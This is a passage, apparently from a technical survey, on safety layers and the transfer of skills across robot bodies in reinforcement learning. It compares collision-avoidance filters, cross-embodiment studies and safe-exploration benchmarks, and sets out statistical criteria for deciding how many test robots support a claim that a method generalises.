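g lists how much moving each joint increases the clearance, b is the clearance still needed, and H sets the penalty on each joint movement. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer makes the same kind of correction, but here g comes from the robot's geometry instead of a neural network.

Suppose two joint movements increase clearance equally. One swings the elbow without moving the gripper and has a penalty of 0.01, while the other moves the gripper and has a penalty of 1.01. To gain 0.05 of clearance, the formula takes 0.0495 from the elbow movement and 0.0005 from the other. Six numbers are enough to fix the gripper's position and orientation, so a seven-joint arm usually has such an elbow movement and a six-joint arm usually does not.

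The table shows averages over three tasks: placing toast, turning on a faucet and making coffee. All nine arms had the same gripper and camera, and the obstacles appeared only during testing.

| Arm (joints) | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3 (6) | 46% | 3% | 45% | 71% |
| Gen3 (7) | 46% | 1% | 36% | 64% |
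| xArm6 (6) | 70% | 11% | 33% | 73% |
| xArm7 (7) | 62% | 10% | 39% | 61% |
| UR5 (6) | 74% | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Panda (7) | 69% | 16% | 31% | 71% |
| iiwa7 (7) | 45% | 9% | 46% | 78% |
| Sawyer (7) | 45% | 7% | 46% | 68% |
| Rizon4 (7) | 61% | 38% | 26% | 45% |

The Gen3 and xArm pairs come close to isolating the effect of an extra joint. With guidance, the six-joint and seven-joint versions of each arm had nearly the same collision rate. Success was lower with seven joints, partly for reasons unrelated to safety. Even with no obstacles, the seven-joint Gen3 turned on the faucet in 53% of attempts, compared with 96% for the six-joint version.

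The average can be misleading for individual robots. On the faucet task, Rizon4 collided in 88% of attempts both with and without guidance, even though the program had an accurate model of the robot's body. EmbodiSteer makes only small corrections to the current movement, so it can't plan a different route in advance, and it offers no formal guarantee.

In hardware tests, collisions in 30 trials fell with guidance from 28 to 2 on a six-joint UR5 and from 30 to 2 on a seven-joint Panda. Successes rose from 12 to 23 on the UR5 and from 13 to 24 on the Panda.

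X-Safe lowered success on its tasks, whereas EmbodiSteer raised it, partly because fixed obstacles in EmbodiSteer's simulations often stopped the robot, so avoiding them also helped it finish. *VLPSA* (2026), which also protects an arm's whole body without retraining its policy, improved collision avoidance in every case, but success rose on some tasks and fell on others.

### The scene model

Such a safeguard also depends on an accurate model of the surroundings. EmbodiSteer's experiments used boxes of known size and position. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters to the obstacles' positions and sizes, and small errors to their angles, the collision rate on the coffee task rose from 2.8% to 6.8% and success fell from 57% to 45%. Beaudin and colleagues tested a milder case on the xArm7. They estimated the obstacle's position from a camera and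 enlarged it by 2 millimeters to allow for error, and the arm completed 20 more runs without a collision.

X-Safe can add a new object to its model once a camera has detected it, but its guarantee doesn't cover moving objects, such as a person walking past. X-Safe adapts an algorithm from *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that obstacles stay still while the robot plans and moves. The paper also assumes that the collision checker never labels a colliding pose as safe.

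The filter in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* handles moving obstacles, including a second robot arm that the researchers drove into the first one's workspace. It works only if the obstacle is slow enough for the arm to get out of the way. The links nearest the base can't always move away because too few joints lie between them and the base, and better software can't remove this limit.

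### Protection while the robot is still learning

Unlike a learned filter, a geometric safeguard can be ready before a robot's first movement, because it doesn't need recorded collisions, a safe prior policy or an unprotected warm-up. It also doesn't depend on a good controller, which matters most early in training. In a demonstration by Beaudin and colleagues, a person deliberately steered the xArm7 towards obstacles, and X-Safe stopped the arm or moved it away. They didn't report the number of trials, but the demonstration resembles early learning more closely than the tests with a trained policy do.

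If an untrained agent on X-Safe's simulated arm collided in 0.04% of steps, as the trained policy did, ten million steps of training would include 4,000 colliding steps, compared with the 250,000 that Safety Gym's target rate would permit. The real figure could be higher, because an untrained agent might approach obstacles more often. In a simulated maze, Jung and colleagues found that their filter intervened much more often after the policy had 50 rounds of training than after 1,900.

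Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe only after training, so its effect on learning is unknown. In simulation, it changed the trained policy's actions in 54% of steps, so a learning algorithm would often be training on the results of movements that the agent had not chosen. They suggest two remedies. The algorithm could treat the safeguard as part of the environment, so that the agent learns what happens when it proposes a movement near an obstacle. Alternatively, it could treat the safeguard as part of the policy and update the policy by passing gradients through the safeguard, which is possible because the correction is differentiable.

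*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried the second approach with a similar correction, which limited an arm's position and, in some tests, its speed. The correction ran during both training and use. When only position was limited, every step stayed within the limits. Average success rose from 75% to 80% with one pretrained model and fell from 83% to 82% with another. Because these models learned by imitating demonstrations, the experiments don't show whether the correction would also work for models that learn by trial and error. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead prepares a policy for interventions by training it on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

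ATACOM comes closer to safe exploration because it was designed for reinforcement learning. It uses the constraints and the robot's current joint angles to construct a set of safe actions, from which the agent can choose freely. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) reused it as a safety layer for already trained policies. Beaudin and colleagues recommend training or fine-tuning policies with X-Safe switched on, but they left this for future work.

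## How many training robots the transfer of skills has needed

A geometric safeguard is built from the new robot's own description, so it doesn't depend on the number of training robots. That number does matter for a learned filter, but the CrossSafe experiments used at most four training robots, too few to show how many a filter needs. Researchers studying skills such as walking and grasping have trained policies on anywhere from one body to several hundred thousand, but they did not impose a separate safety constraint, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety.

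### About 1,000 legged robots

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods. The program varied the size of the links, the range of the joints and the number of knees per leg. Changing the number of knees also changes the action dimension. They kept about a fifth of the robots for testing and trained on the other 817.

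The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a separate expert policy to walk on each training robot. They then collected about 2.5 million steps of demonstrations from each expert and trained a single "student" network to copy the experts' actions. The student received a description of every joint and its motor and produced one command per joint, so it could control robots with different numbers of joints. To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained separate students on between 5% and 100% of the training robots and tested them all on the same unseen robots.

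The average reward on unseen robots rose from 18 with 5% of the training robots (about 41) to nearly 30 with all 817. In separate tests within each class, performance stopped improving at around 100 training robots for quadrupeds and hexapods, but was still improving for humanoids when all the available training robots had been used. Student policies trained on only one class transferred poorly to the others, and their reward on the mixed test set was between a fifth and a half of that of the student trained on all classes.

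The full student also controlled two real robots without further training. The Unitree Go2 quadruped walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and kept walking, but with a limp, when the researchers restricted one rear knee. The Unitree H1 humanoid walked on flat mats, though less well. Both bodies were fairly similar to those used in training, because the researchers had based the generated robots' dimensions and motors partly on these two models. The generated humanoid most like the H1 differed from it by about 10 centimeters in height.

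### When a few robots are enough

Far fewer robots can be enough if the new one closely resembles them. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a model of how quadrupeds move, trained on seven robots with twelve inputs each and the same leg structure. The model also receives each robot's dimensions, mass and motor strength. A policy trained inside this model kept an unseen Unitree Go1 walking for an average of 974 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 996 for a policy trained on the Go1 itself. A policy that received the same description of the robot but was trained without the model averaged 602.

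The choice of training robots can matter as much as their number. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) trained policies to make small simulated humanoids stand up after a fall. On Wolfgang, a robot not in the training set, success rose from 37% with one training robot to 86% with four. Training on three robots with extreme proportions, and none in between, gave at most 16%. Wolfgang was also the easiest case. When Spraggett held out each of the other six robots in turn and trained on the rest, success on the held-out robot was 17% to 42%.

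### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

*AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways in which a robot can be new. In interpolation, it has the same link structure as the training robots but different dimensions. In extrapolation, it has a different link structure. In composition, it combines parts that the agent has seen only on separate robots. The agents learned to reach a target or push a block by trial and error in simulation.

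The similarity column below compares numerical descriptions of the new robot and the training robots, with 1 meaning the closest match.

| Test | Training robots | New robot | Similarity | Result without further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Ten versions of a simple arm | Another version | 0.80 | Reaching score of 61.9, against 25.6 for training on that arm alone |
| Interpolation | Ten rescaled Franka Panda arms | The original Panda | 0.76 | Low scores |
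| Composition | Five combinations of arms, simple bodies and tools | A UR5 arm with a stick | 0.47 | Struggled with reaching, did better at pushing |
| Composition | A plate that pushes and a UR5 with a stick that reaches | A UR5 that pushes with a plate | 0.49 | Far below training on the new robot |
| Extrapolation | Sticks, linked rods and other simple bodies | A chain | 0.45 | Did better at reaching than pushing |
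| Extrapolation | Nine arms | A WidowX arm | 0.42 | 0% success at pushing |

The reaching score of 61.9 is the average reward above that of an agent acting at random, not a percentage. Much of the advantage on the simple arm came from making the agent choose from a fixed list of joint movements. Without this change, the agent trained on ten arms scored 24.0, slightly below the agent trained on the test arm. The result shows that a policy can transfer to a very similar arm, but it does not show that training on more bodies more than doubled the score.

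Practice on the new robot helped, but on the harder reaching tests, the transferred agent still did much worse after 30,000 steps than an agent trained on that robot from the start.

Nine arms may be too few. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated about 800,000 simulated arms and collected roughly a million successful demonstrations of tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. Their policy succeeded in 63.0% of episodes with unseen arms in unseen rooms. Training on half of the arms lowered success to 56.5%, and training on an eighth, or about 100,000, lowered it to 36.2%. The same program generated the training and test arms, so by AnyBody's classification this test is closer to interpolation than extrapolation.

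Training on hundreds of thousands of robot bodies may not be the only way to get such results. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled the unseen arms with 41.1% success, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct on the same kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra reached 54.8% when it had twice as many steps.

On real arms, OmniAct succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with a Franka Panda and 13 of 20 with an OpenYAM, a light, short arm at the edge of the training range. Fan and colleagues trained a second policy on the same demonstrations but without a description of each arm's joints. In simulation, this policy did only five percentage points worse than OmniAct, but on the real arms it succeeded in 11 trials with the Panda and none with the OpenYAM. A test set drawn from the same generator as the training set can therefore understate how much a policy depends on such a description.

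### More bodies or more data?

Like the CrossSafe experiments, OmniAct cannot separate the effect of more robot bodies from the effect of more data. Each arm had only about 1.3 demonstrations on average, and removing arms also removed demonstrations.

In *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*, Shojaei (2026) tried to separate the effect of more source robots from the effect of more data by fixing the total number of demonstrations. The network had a shared core and separate input and output layers for each robot. After training it on the source robots, Shojaei froze the core and trained new input and output layers on 20 demonstrations from the new robot. When each added source robot brought its own demonstrations, so that the total grew, success on a simulated Panda rose from 57% to 94%.

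Shojaei then divided 60 demonstrations among one to six source robots, so that one robot supplied all 60 or six supplied ten each. Across seven held-out robots, moving from one source robot to six changed success by −2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.2 to +3.4. A second experiment varied the total as well:

| Total demonstrations | Success with one source robot | Three | Six | Six minus one, 95% interval |
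|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43.6% | 37.7% | 42.6% | −4.4 to +2.4 points |
| 60 | 51.0% | 48.0% | 48.6% | −12.0 to +6.0 points |
| 120 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 45.9% | −14.9 to +0.7 points |

Shojaei concludes that collecting more data from fewer robots is better. The results don't establish this, because every interval includes zero. They show no benefit from a greater variety of robots at this scale, but they are compatible with a modest benefit or a larger loss.

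In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with much more data. They trained a model on a single two-armed robot and then fine-tuned it on others. It adapted at least as well as models first trained on data from 22 robots. The single-robot data was also more consistent, and they say they are not trying to prove that training on one robot is always better.

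Ai and colleagues checked the effect of data themselves by keeping only 5% of their training robots, about 41, and giving the student more demonstrations from each. Performance was already close to its peak with four times the original data. Shojaei objects that this comparison doesn't hold the total amount of data fixed. That is a fair criticism of the main curve, where data grew with the number of robots, but the check still shows that more data from the same robots could not replace new bodies. It leaves open whether 817 robots would have done as well with a twentieth as many demonstrations from each.

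Two smaller studies suggest that variety can help even without more data. Spraggett reports training each policy for 600,000 steps, shared among the training robots, so the rise from 37% to 86% on Wolfgang is hard to explain by the amount of data. However, the training sets also differed in which robots they included. *H-Zero* (2025) describes dividing 8,192 parallel simulations evenly among the training robots. Policies trained on a broader set still did better on unseen robots, especially when the set included very different bodies.

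Shojaei's experiment gives good reason not to confuse the effect of more robot bodies with the effect of more data, but it doesn't overturn the larger study. It used at most six source robots and 120 demonstrations, and Shojaei acknowledges that variety might help with larger budgets. It also measured success after the new robot had supplied 20 demonstrations, as Shi and colleagues did after fine-tuning. Those demonstrations can teach a policy about the new body directly, leaving less to gain from varied training bodies. Variety helped most clearly in studies that gave the policy no practice on the new robot.

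A policy may still need fine-tuning on a new robot even after training on many bodies. In *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 100 simulated bodies and found that it performed worse on a new body before fine-tuning there than after. If that fine-tuning happens on hardware, the robot needs protection while it learns, and a safety filter meant to provide it would have to work from the first movement.

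### Why a transferred skill may not be a safe one

Average reward can stay high despite rare failures. Suppose a policy earns 30 in a normal episode on a new robot, but the robot falls in one episode out of 100 and the policy earns nothing in that episode. The average reward is 29.7, a loss of 1%. If the safety constraint allows a fall in only one episode out of 1,000, the robot falls ten times as often as allowed. Averaging over robots can also hide failures, because a policy that works on 190 new robots and fails completely on ten still keeps 95% of the reward.

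Ai and colleagues used a reward that combines walking and safety. For quadrupeds and hexapods, following the commanded speed perfectly earns 2 points per step, and a collision between parts of the robot's own body subtracts 1 point. A robot could therefore hit itself and still receive a positive reward for that step. The student was trained to minimize the average difference between its actions and the expert's, without using the collision penalty directly. An error that causes a fall therefore counts no more than a harmless error of the same size.

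Other measures do not report safety separately. Parakh and colleagues penalized agents during training for moving joints beyond set limits, but their reaching score measures only how close the arm gets to the target and whether it stays there. In OmniAct's hardware tests on the OpenYAM, three policies designed for other arms all received a label meaning that a policy "fails or behaves completely unsafely" on every attempt. This label does not distinguish an arm that never moves from one that hits the table.

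Safety could be easier to transfer than a skill in some cases. A safety filter for a slow arm may only need to stop the arm, which takes much less coordination than picking up a cup. But a walking robot may fall if it stops.

Small hardware trials also can't rule out rare failures. The quadruped policy trained with a learned model completed ten one-minute trials on each of two real robots without a fall. At 95% confidence, the true fall rate for each robot could still be as high as about 26% per trial.

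## What published tests cover and what a claim of generality requires

Researchers studying walking and grasping have tested policies on dozens or hundreds of robots. Papers on safe exploration tend to use far fewer, and often the same few, which limits the claims their results can support.

### Robots and tasks in twelve papers

This section draws on twelve papers. Ten are from 2025 and 2026 and came from searches of a preprint server for work on safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning. The other two are older. Because this is a convenience sample, it shows some of the field's habits but can't be used to estimate how widespread they are.

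Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, gave an agent's worst episodes extra weight during training. They tested this on Point and Car, each with three Safety Gym tasks. They wrote that they expected the results to extend to Doggo, but they did not test it because it takes about ten times as long to train. If one Doggo run takes as long as ten Point or Car runs, adding Doggo's three tasks would have made the total training time six times as long. The expectation was far from certain, since Ray and colleagues had found CPO's constraint only about half as effective on Doggo as on the simpler robots. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, also used only Point and Car in their safety tests.

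Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that agents often break their limits during training because they underestimate costs. An agent over its limit looks for actions with low predicted costs, and tends to find those whose costs its network has underestimated. Suppose several actions have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A single prediction averages 10, but the lower of two averages 9, and the lowest of five averages about 8.1.

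Gao and colleagues' method stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. In Safety Gym, they tested it only on Point and Car, but they also trained running robots, including the Ant and the half-cheetah, under a speed limit. The example above suggests why it would be useful to include harder bodies in the obstacle tests too. A robot with more inputs has more actions to choose from, so the underestimation could be worse, and tests on Point and Car, which have only two inputs each, would not show this.

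Other recent papers divide their robots similarly. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Point and Car for navigation, and running or swimming robots for speed limits. So do *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026). *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a ball and a driving simulator. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) combines speed limits with the Circle task.

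The sample also includes *RECREG* (2026), which uses Point, Car and an Atari submarine game, and *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), which uses a cart-pole and the Ant. The last two papers, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, both include a real race car. Dashes in the table mark seed counts the survey did not collect.

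| Paper | Robots | Tasks or limits | Largest action dimension | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz and colleagues | Point, Car | Goal, Button, Push | 2 | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Point, Car | Goal, Button | 2 | 5 |
| *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* | Hopper, Walker, Ant, half-cheetah | Speed limit, Circle | 8 | – |
| *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Point, Car, ball, road car, Ant, half-cheetah, humanoid, Swimmer | Navigation, driving, speed limit | 17 | – |
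| Gao and colleagues | Point, Car; running robots including Ant and half-cheetah | Goal, Circle, Button, speed limit | At least 8 | 6 |
| *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Point, Car, Ant, half-cheetah, humanoid, Swimmer | Goal, Circle, speed limit | 17 | 6 |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Cart-pole, Point, race car, walker, humanoid | Swing-up, Goal, driving, joint limits | 21 | 5 |
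| *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* | Point, Car, half-cheetah, Hopper, Ant, humanoid | Button, Push, speed limit | 17 | – |
| *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* | Point, Car, Hopper, Walker, Ant, humanoid | Navigation, speed limit | 17 | – |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (main tests) | Pendulum, cart-pole, real race car | Swing-up, driving | 2 | 5; 3 on the car |
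| *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* | Cart-pole, Ant | Balancing, walking | 8 | – |
| *RECREG* | Point, Car; a game submarine | Goal, Seaquest | 2 | 5 |

In four of the twelve papers, every robot listed in the table has at most two inputs. Five papers include a humanoid with 17 or 21 inputs, but researchers rarely test methods on robots that have many inputs and must also avoid obstacles. Six papers include both navigation tasks and limits on speed or joints. In all six, the robots that navigate are vehicles or balls with two inputs, while the walkers, runners and humanoids only have to obey the limits. Success under a speed limit is weak evidence that a humanoid could walk around obstacles. None of the tests in the table uses a robot arm.

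The term "high-dimensional" can also be misleading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the race car because the agent receives 45 numbers at each step, built from five past measurements of the car's state, but the car has only two control inputs.

The theory in that paper illustrates why the test body matters even for a method with a proof. The method draws M random models of the robot's dynamics and accepts only policies that are safe in all of them. The safety guarantee requires:

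M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − e^(−kD))

Here δ is the acceptable chance that none of the models is close to the truth, D is the number of state dimensions, and k depends on how complicated the dynamics may be and how close the best model must be to the truth. If δ = 0.05 and k = 1, a pendulum with two state dimensions needs 21 models, and an arm with fourteen needs 3.6 million. Far fewer models were enough in the experiments, but results from a pendulum can't show whether that would also be true of an arm.

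Some claims are much broader than the tests behind them. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, present a general framework that alternates between enlarging the region where the robot can stay safe and improving the model of its environment. They prove that the process converges and report no violations on classic control tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that their method could make learning safer in large language models, autonomous driving and robotics. A general proof is a good reason to try a method on a new body, but the method still needs testing there because the body may not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

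### The case for narrow tests

Computing time is the most obvious reason to use few robots. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) reports that six methods took between 4.8 and 6.6 hours per million training steps on two running robots. Running one seed of every method on both robots takes about 71 hours in total, so five seeds would take about 15 days if run one after another. At a similar speed, the 100 million steps Doggo received in Safety Gym would take about 25 days per run, although methods that reuse stored experience usually need fewer steps.

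Faster simulators such as CRAX, from Tomilin and colleagues, have weakened this argument. A researcher who left out a robot for lack of computing time in 2022 might be able to include it now.

Familiar robots also make it easier to compare methods. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the settings for competing methods from their original papers, which had used the same environments. On an unfamiliar robot, researchers would have to find good settings for every competing method. But tests with the same name can differ. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* makes each step of the navigation simulator 2.5 times as long to speed up learning, following earlier work. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward a limit of 25, the robot can then spend 2.5 times as much simulated time in danger.

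A third argument is that simple controls make it easier to study safety separately from the general difficulty of learning. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks from the video game Doom. With the full controls, an agent can press 864 combinations of buttons and aim with two continuous controls. They also provide simplified controls, which leave 54 combinations in a task where the agent must climb down a cave without a damaging fall. They criticize Safety-Gymnasium's tasks as basically two-dimensional because they involve no vertical movement, which means the physics mostly makes the robot harder to control.

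Part of the danger with a real robot is often that it is hard to control. Replacing Doggo with Point makes the experiment easier to interpret, but it also removes the risk of stumbling into a hazard.

Narrow tests are most useful for finding out why a method works. Kim, Shin and colleagues studied resets, which periodically erase an agent's network but keep its stored experience, to stop early experience from having too much influence. In their Point and Car tests, plain resets made unsafe behavior rise sharply because the agent had lost its knowledge of what to avoid. Training two agents, resetting them at different times and relying mostly on the one that had not just been reset largely prevented this. The sudden rise after a reset is good evidence that lost knowledge caused it, but much weaker evidence of how large the rise would be on a legged robot, which would also have to relearn how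 to stand.

### Matching each claim to a test

"Works on different robots" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Test it needs | What the experimenter may change for each test robot |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on these bodies | Train and evaluate it on every robot named | Settings, if the paper reports them |
| It works when retrained on new bodies | Choose the settings on some robots, then train on others | Nothing; only the training is repeated |
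| A trained policy or filter transfers to similar bodies | Train on some robots, then test without training on others that have the same structure but different dimensions, masses or motors | The description of the robot |
| It transfers to different structures | The same, but with test robots that have a different number or arrangement of links | The description of the robot |

The papers in the survey mostly support the first claim, and Markowitz and colleagues' results show how easily it can be confused with the second. In tests without a cost limit, one setting of their method earned more total reward at a lower cost than the standard methods in five of six environments, but the sixth needed a milder setting. They also chose a different penalty for each task, from 0.025 per unsafe event in Push to 0.075 in Goal. These results show that the method can work in all six environments after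 some adjustment, but the second claim requires it to work without any.

Gao and colleagues came closer to using unchanged settings. In every environment, their method compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbors among the stored unsafe states. But they chose ten after trying several values in some of the same environments. A test of the second claim would run the finished method on a robot that wasn't used to develop it.

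The last two claims require tests on held-out robots. The experimenter must also exclude those robots from the training data of any pretrained component, which Tabbara and colleagues could not guarantee for CrossSafe's encoders. Tests on rescaled versions of the training robots support only the third claim, because they measure what Parakh and colleagues call interpolation.

A safeguard such as X-Safe, which is computed from a robot's description file, needs a version of the second test in which the designer fixes the program and its margins, then supplies descriptions of new robots. Beaudin and colleagues came close to this, but they adjusted two settings for their second arm.

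### Requirements for the benchmark

A benchmark should test every sensible combination of body, task and constraint. In the surveyed papers, the humanoid differs from Point in its body, task and safety constraint, so any of the three could explain a difference in results. Testing Point under a speed limit and the humanoid among obstacles would help to separate their effects.

The threshold must also be low enough that a well-trained agent without a constraint would exceed it. Some of CRAX's thresholds were too high. Markowitz and colleagues ensured that theirs were low enough by setting each one at half the cost of a trained agent that ignored costs. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy set HASARD's limits by experiment, aiming for a substantial challenge with some room for error.

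Setting the threshold at half the unconstrained cost makes tasks more comparable in difficulty, but not in safety. If an unconstrained arm collides in 200 steps per episode and an unconstrained Point robot in 40, their thresholds are 100 and 20, so the arm can collide five times as often as the Point robot and still pass. Researchers should therefore report the absolute cost as well as whether each robot stayed within its threshold.

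Other limits also need scaling to the body. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* lists speed limits of 0.74 for Hopper, 1.41 for Humanoid, 2.34 for Walker and 2.62 for Ant. Researchers commonly set such limits at half the top speed each robot reaches after unconstrained PPO training. If these limits follow that rule, Hopper's top speed is about 1.5 and Ant's is about 5.2. A shared limit of 2 would then never restrict Hopper but would hold Ant to 38% of its top speed.

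This rule depends on how long the robot trains before anyone measures its top speed. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* uses one million steps, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses ten million, by which time the same robot may run faster. Half of a robot's top speed is also a poor measure of how badly it could hurt somebody, because a heavy robot can do more damage than a light one at the same speed. A benchmark meant to measure danger might limit impact energy instead.

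Even with scaled speed limits, a shared cost threshold of 25 can mean different things in different tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of costs in Safety-Gymnasium depends on the task. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, touching a wall in a Circle task adds a cost of 1 per step, while entering a hazard in a Goal task adds a cost proportional to how far in the robot goes. A total of 25 could come from 25 steps touching a wall or from 100 steps just inside a hazard at 0.25 per step.

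Each method must also get the same tuning effort, for example the same number of trial runs on each development robot. Identical settings are not enough, because they may suit one method better than another, as the clip range did in CRAX. Markowitz and colleagues changed how FOCOPS, a method they compared against their own, adjusts its penalty weight, and found that this made its training much more stable. Without that change, their own method would probably have looked better by comparison.

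*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it is learning, so experimenters should count violations from the first training step. They should also count violations during any warm-up, tuning runs on the test robot and training of a backup controller, since any of these could damage a real robot.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* goes further than most papers by reporting the largest cost measured at any point in training. In simulation, however, each measurement is normally an average over 128 episodes. If the limit is 25, and one episode has a cost of 1,000 while the other 127 each have a cost of 15, the average is 22.7, which is within the limit. Reporting the cost of the worst episode alongside the average would reveal such an episode.

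"Zero violations" can have a similarly narrow meaning. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase for training in which the average cost stays below 25. A robot that did something unsafe in 20 steps of every episode would have no violations by this definition. In the paper's navigation tasks, the claim applies only after an early period in which the untrained robot exceeds the limit.

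A benchmark should report results for each body as well as averages. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, one competing method came close to the proposed method's safety guarantee on the cart-pole but not on the Ant. An average across bodies would hide this difference. A benchmark should also score different kinds of success separately. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, does this for constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer, so a good score on one cannot offset a poor score on another.

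### How many bodies are enough?

A benchmark can test only some of the robots that a general claim covers. Suppose an experimenter draws n robots at random from the intended population, such as all six-joint and seven-joint arms on sale, and decides in advance what counts as success. If the method fails on a fraction p of that population, the chance that it succeeds on all n test robots is (1 − p)^n.

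The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A method that succeeds on all five robots could still, at 95% confidence, fail on as much as 45% of the population (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

| Robots tested, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
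| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the method succeeds on four of five robots, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. At the lower end, a method would succeed on four or more robots only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would succeed on four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With one failure, a five-robot test is too small to distinguish a method that usually fails from one that almost always works. If the method succeeds on all five, the equivalent two-sided interval runs from 48% to 100%.

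More seeds cannot replace more robots, because six seeds on each of two robots give a better estimate for those two but no information about a third. The result for each robot is also uncertain, and the same formula applies. After five safe training runs on one robot, the chance that the next run will be unsafe could still be as high as 45%.

Training runs can differ even when experimenters try to repeat them exactly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that two groups of simulated driving agents, trained with the same configuration and the same four seeds, had catastrophe rates that differed by 11.5 percentage points. A difference of that size between two methods or two robots might therefore reflect only variation between runs.

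Testing 29 robots is realistic in simulation. At the speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for the Point robot in CRAX, simulating 500 million steps for each of 29 robots with ten seeds would take less than six days on one graphics processor. More complicated bodies would take longer to simulate, and learning would add time. CRAX has only eight robots, but a program can generate others, as Ai and colleagues did for their walking experiments. A generator also allows robots to be drawn at random, although the results then apply only to the kinds of robot it can produce.

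If a claim covers tasks and constraints as well as bodies, the experimenter can test random combinations of all three. Success on 29 combinations would support an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate among such combinations. But if some failed, the cause would be hard to find, because few of the combinations would differ in only one respect. A thorough benchmark would therefore include both a random sample, to estimate how common failures are, and a smaller set of robots, each tested on every task and constraint, to help explain them.

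### Hand-picked and near-identical robots

The bounds above assume random selection, but the surveyed papers mostly use robots from standard test suites. Suppose half the intended population has wheels and half has legs, and a method works on every wheeled robot and fails on every legged one. An experimenter who chooses five wheeled robots will see five successes, and the formula will give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 50%. If the five robots were chosen at random, the chance that all of them had wheels would be only 1 in 32.

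A selection of test robots can favor a method even if nobody intended it to. Markowitz and colleagues understandably left out Doggo because of its training time. But robots that take a long time to train are often hard to control, so a method may be more likely to fail on them than on the robots that were tested.

Near-identical robots are a problem even if nobody favors the easy ones, because they tend to succeed or fail together. A standard approximation for this is:

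effective number of robots = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here the n robots come in groups of m similar ones, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Eight robots in two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.8, provide about as much evidence as 8/3.4 = 2.4 independent robots. If all eight succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 72%, compared with 31% for eight independent robots. Point and Car are both small floor vehicles with two inputs, so success on both may provide little more evidence than success on one.

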